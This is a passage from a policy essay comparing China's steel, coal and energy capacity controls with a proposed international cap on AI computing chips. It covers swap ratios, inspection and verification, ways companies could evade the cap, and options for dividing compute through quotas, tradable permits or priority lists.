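Suppose a government copied China's steel swaps for chips and a holder retired 150,000 old chips for 100,000 new ones, each three times as fast (again, assumed numbers). The swap ratio is 1.5:1, as in the current steel rules. The number of chips falls by 50,000. Measured in old chips, however, computing power rises from 150,000 to 300,000, so it doubles. The general rule is:

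new computing power ÷ old computing power = relative speed of new chips ÷ swap ratio

Suppose a holder has 150,000 old chips and must retire 1.5 of them for each new chip, which does the work of three old ones. Replacing them all would double its computing power. To keep computing power level, it would have to retire three old chips for each new one. If a third of the old chips had been idle, the computing it actually did could triple, from the equivalent of 100,000 old chips to 300,000.

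Steelmakers exploited a similar gap between registered capacity and real output. China's officials had to estimate a furnace's output from its size, and many mills could reportedly produce 50 percent more than the estimate. This gap should be easier to close for chips. Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100-equivalents, so a chip three times as fast as an H100 would count as three. A chip can't exceed its rated speed, but it can run well below it, and Scher and colleagues call 50 percent of the rated speed in training "realistic but optimistic". A holder could therefore still get more from the same allowance by running its chips more efficiently.

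The planner also has to know what happens to the old chips. Unlike a demolished furnace, a retired chip can be sold to a buyer who could keep using it. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and owners may not resell parts without permission. This is stricter than China's steel rules, which let an owner keep its old furnace running until just before the new one started.

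If holders could sell their allowances, the planner could learn from the price how much the computing was worth. The coal quota that attracted 300 bids from nine companies shows how much hidden demand a sale can reveal. But the cheapest steel credits probably came from idle plants, and the cheapest permits for owning chips would likewise come from idle chips. Permits for chip-hours would reduce this problem if planners based them on past use, since idle chips would have earned none.

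A few rich developers could still buy most of the permits. A limit on each company's holdings would prevent that, but might leave too few buyers to set a useful price. MIIT decided to end sales of steel capacity between independent firms from 2028, even though that market had many more buyers and sellers.

### Checking without relying on the holder

Beijing found many of the worst violations without help from the governments responsible for them. Central inspectors counted 71 unapproved energy-intensive projects under construction in Shanxi, and a tip-off exposed the disguised steel plant that a county in Ningxia had itself registered.

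Under a compute cap, companies would have reason to under-report their compute, and regional governments that wanted data centres would have reason not to check carefully. The AI Futures Project would place auditors inside companies, with access like that of trusted employees, and protect whistleblowers. Under a stricter proposal by Scher and colleagues, companies could not start a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. Governments would also have to update a register of large chip clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before chips were moved.

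China's inspectors could rely on the Party's control over careers, and few other governments have anything similar. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes this objection about the United States, where private companies own the laboratories and data centres, courts rule on property claims, Congress controls federal spending, and states influence energy and construction. He argues that a government that can do one difficult thing can't necessarily do another. An American cap would need its own inspectors with powers written into law, and companies would no doubt challenge those powers in court.

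Inspectors would also see trade secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and their draft bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a site. Steel inspectors rarely had this problem, because they could measure a furnace without learning anything useful to a competitor.

### Where chips differ from furnaces

Comparing chips to blast furnaces makes a compute cap look too easy to enforce. China's 2017 campaign against small induction furnaces is a better guide, because owners left these furnaces unregistered and sometimes took them apart before inspections. Officials had already been trying to eliminate them for about 15 years, and chips are easier to move and hide.

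Larger data centres are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would together hold about as many chips as one site that is hard to hide. Slow connections between the sites would make them less useful for a single large training run, but they could still be used to answer users' queries.

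Inspectors can see that a plant is making steel, but they can't easily tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a new model or running an old one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore lists the properties of training runs and the uses of finished systems, along with the amount of computing, among the claims governments might need to check. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that inspectors could monitor securely from a distance.

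A developer that has used up its allowance can also rent chips abroad over the internet, whereas foreign steel has to be brought in through a port. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argues that if the United States keeps restricting China's access to advanced AI, it will eventually have to restrict cloud services too. To prevent developers from getting around a national allowance this way, the allowance would have to count rented computing, including from foreign providers.

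Ordinary consumer chips could also become a problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that *Plan A* leaves them alone at first. If production were heading for about twice its current level, the plan's designers would consider cap-and-trade for consumer chips, redesigning them to be useless for AI training, or both.

Ownership of compute is far more concentrated than ownership was in Chinese industry. Bornstein and Bedi describe the market for the most advanced AI as an oligopoly. In 2006 the NDRC had to set energy targets for 1,000 large firms without time to study them, while a compute planner could know every major holder well. Each holder would also have more power to resist, because it would be hard for the government to make an example of a company that ran a large part of the country's AI.

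Compute differs most from energy, steel and coal in how quickly people learn to do more with the same equipment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for a five-year plan, the same chips could by the end do training that would need 243 times as much computing today (3⁵). By comparison, China's thermal power stations cut their coal use per kilowatt-hour by 0.9 percent between 2020 and 2025.

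A cap might even speed up efficiency gains. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. Such gains would help people who want cheaper and cleaner AI, but a cap meant to slow dangerous systems would weaken as companies adapted to it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods. China's energy programme had no such restriction and encouraged factories to become more efficient.

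### Three ways to divide it

A government could set **administrative quotas**, giving each large holder a fixed amount of compute. With so few holders, it could study each one properly. It could also start quickly. The 276-day rule reduced coal output within months, without the long negotiations that preceded the steel closures. Guizhou's list of 250 energy users shows that officials can set a cap for each named firm and connect its meters to a central platform.

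These cases support quotas most strongly in an emergency, when a rough division now is more useful than a good one next year. Over a longer period, officials would have to keep deciding how much computing each company deserved. That question is much harder than the one facing the official in Chenzhou, and even he couldn't verify what his local firms reported.

**Tradable permits.** If the planner can't know what computing is worth to each company, it can let companies bid for allowances. The best Chinese evidence for this is the bidding for the coal quota, along with the years in which provinces kept their energy targets low by hiding how much they could achieve. Auctions would also make companies pay for their allowances instead of rewarding them for having expanded early.

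Fairness is another argument for auctions. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey ways to share the gains from AI, including state-issued compute permits, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect that if AI could do every essential task, almost all income would eventually go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. A government that auctioned permits could collect some of that income and spend it on public research or payments to citizens.

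Trading had little effect in China's energy programme, but that is weak evidence against permits, because provinces could often escape or loosen the caps that were supposed to create demand. Europe's carbon market had a similar problem at first because, as Christoph notes, regulators issued too many permits and prices crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers are now about 47 percent below their starting level, though other climate policies must have contributed. A compute market would need a tight cap from the start, and a unit that holders couldn't inflate as steelmakers did.

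**Priority lists with a reserve.** A government could rank uses in advance, protect the most important, and hold back some computing power for unforeseen needs. For example, hospitals and emergency services might come first and the largest new training runs last. The 2021 power cuts are the best argument for this, because local officials had to decide in a hurry who would lose power. The coal model also supports it, since the choice of which mines to exempt determined whether there was a severe shortage or none.

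China also tried a ranked list with a reserve during the coal shortage of 2016, when the NDRC let selected mines raise output in steps as prices rose. The ranking was sensible, but the mines added too little coal, too late. A compute reserve would have to be larger, and someone would need the authority to release it within days. The list would also have to be short, because officials could not use it to decide whom to cut first if every company could argue its way into the top group, as provinces tried to do with their national projects.
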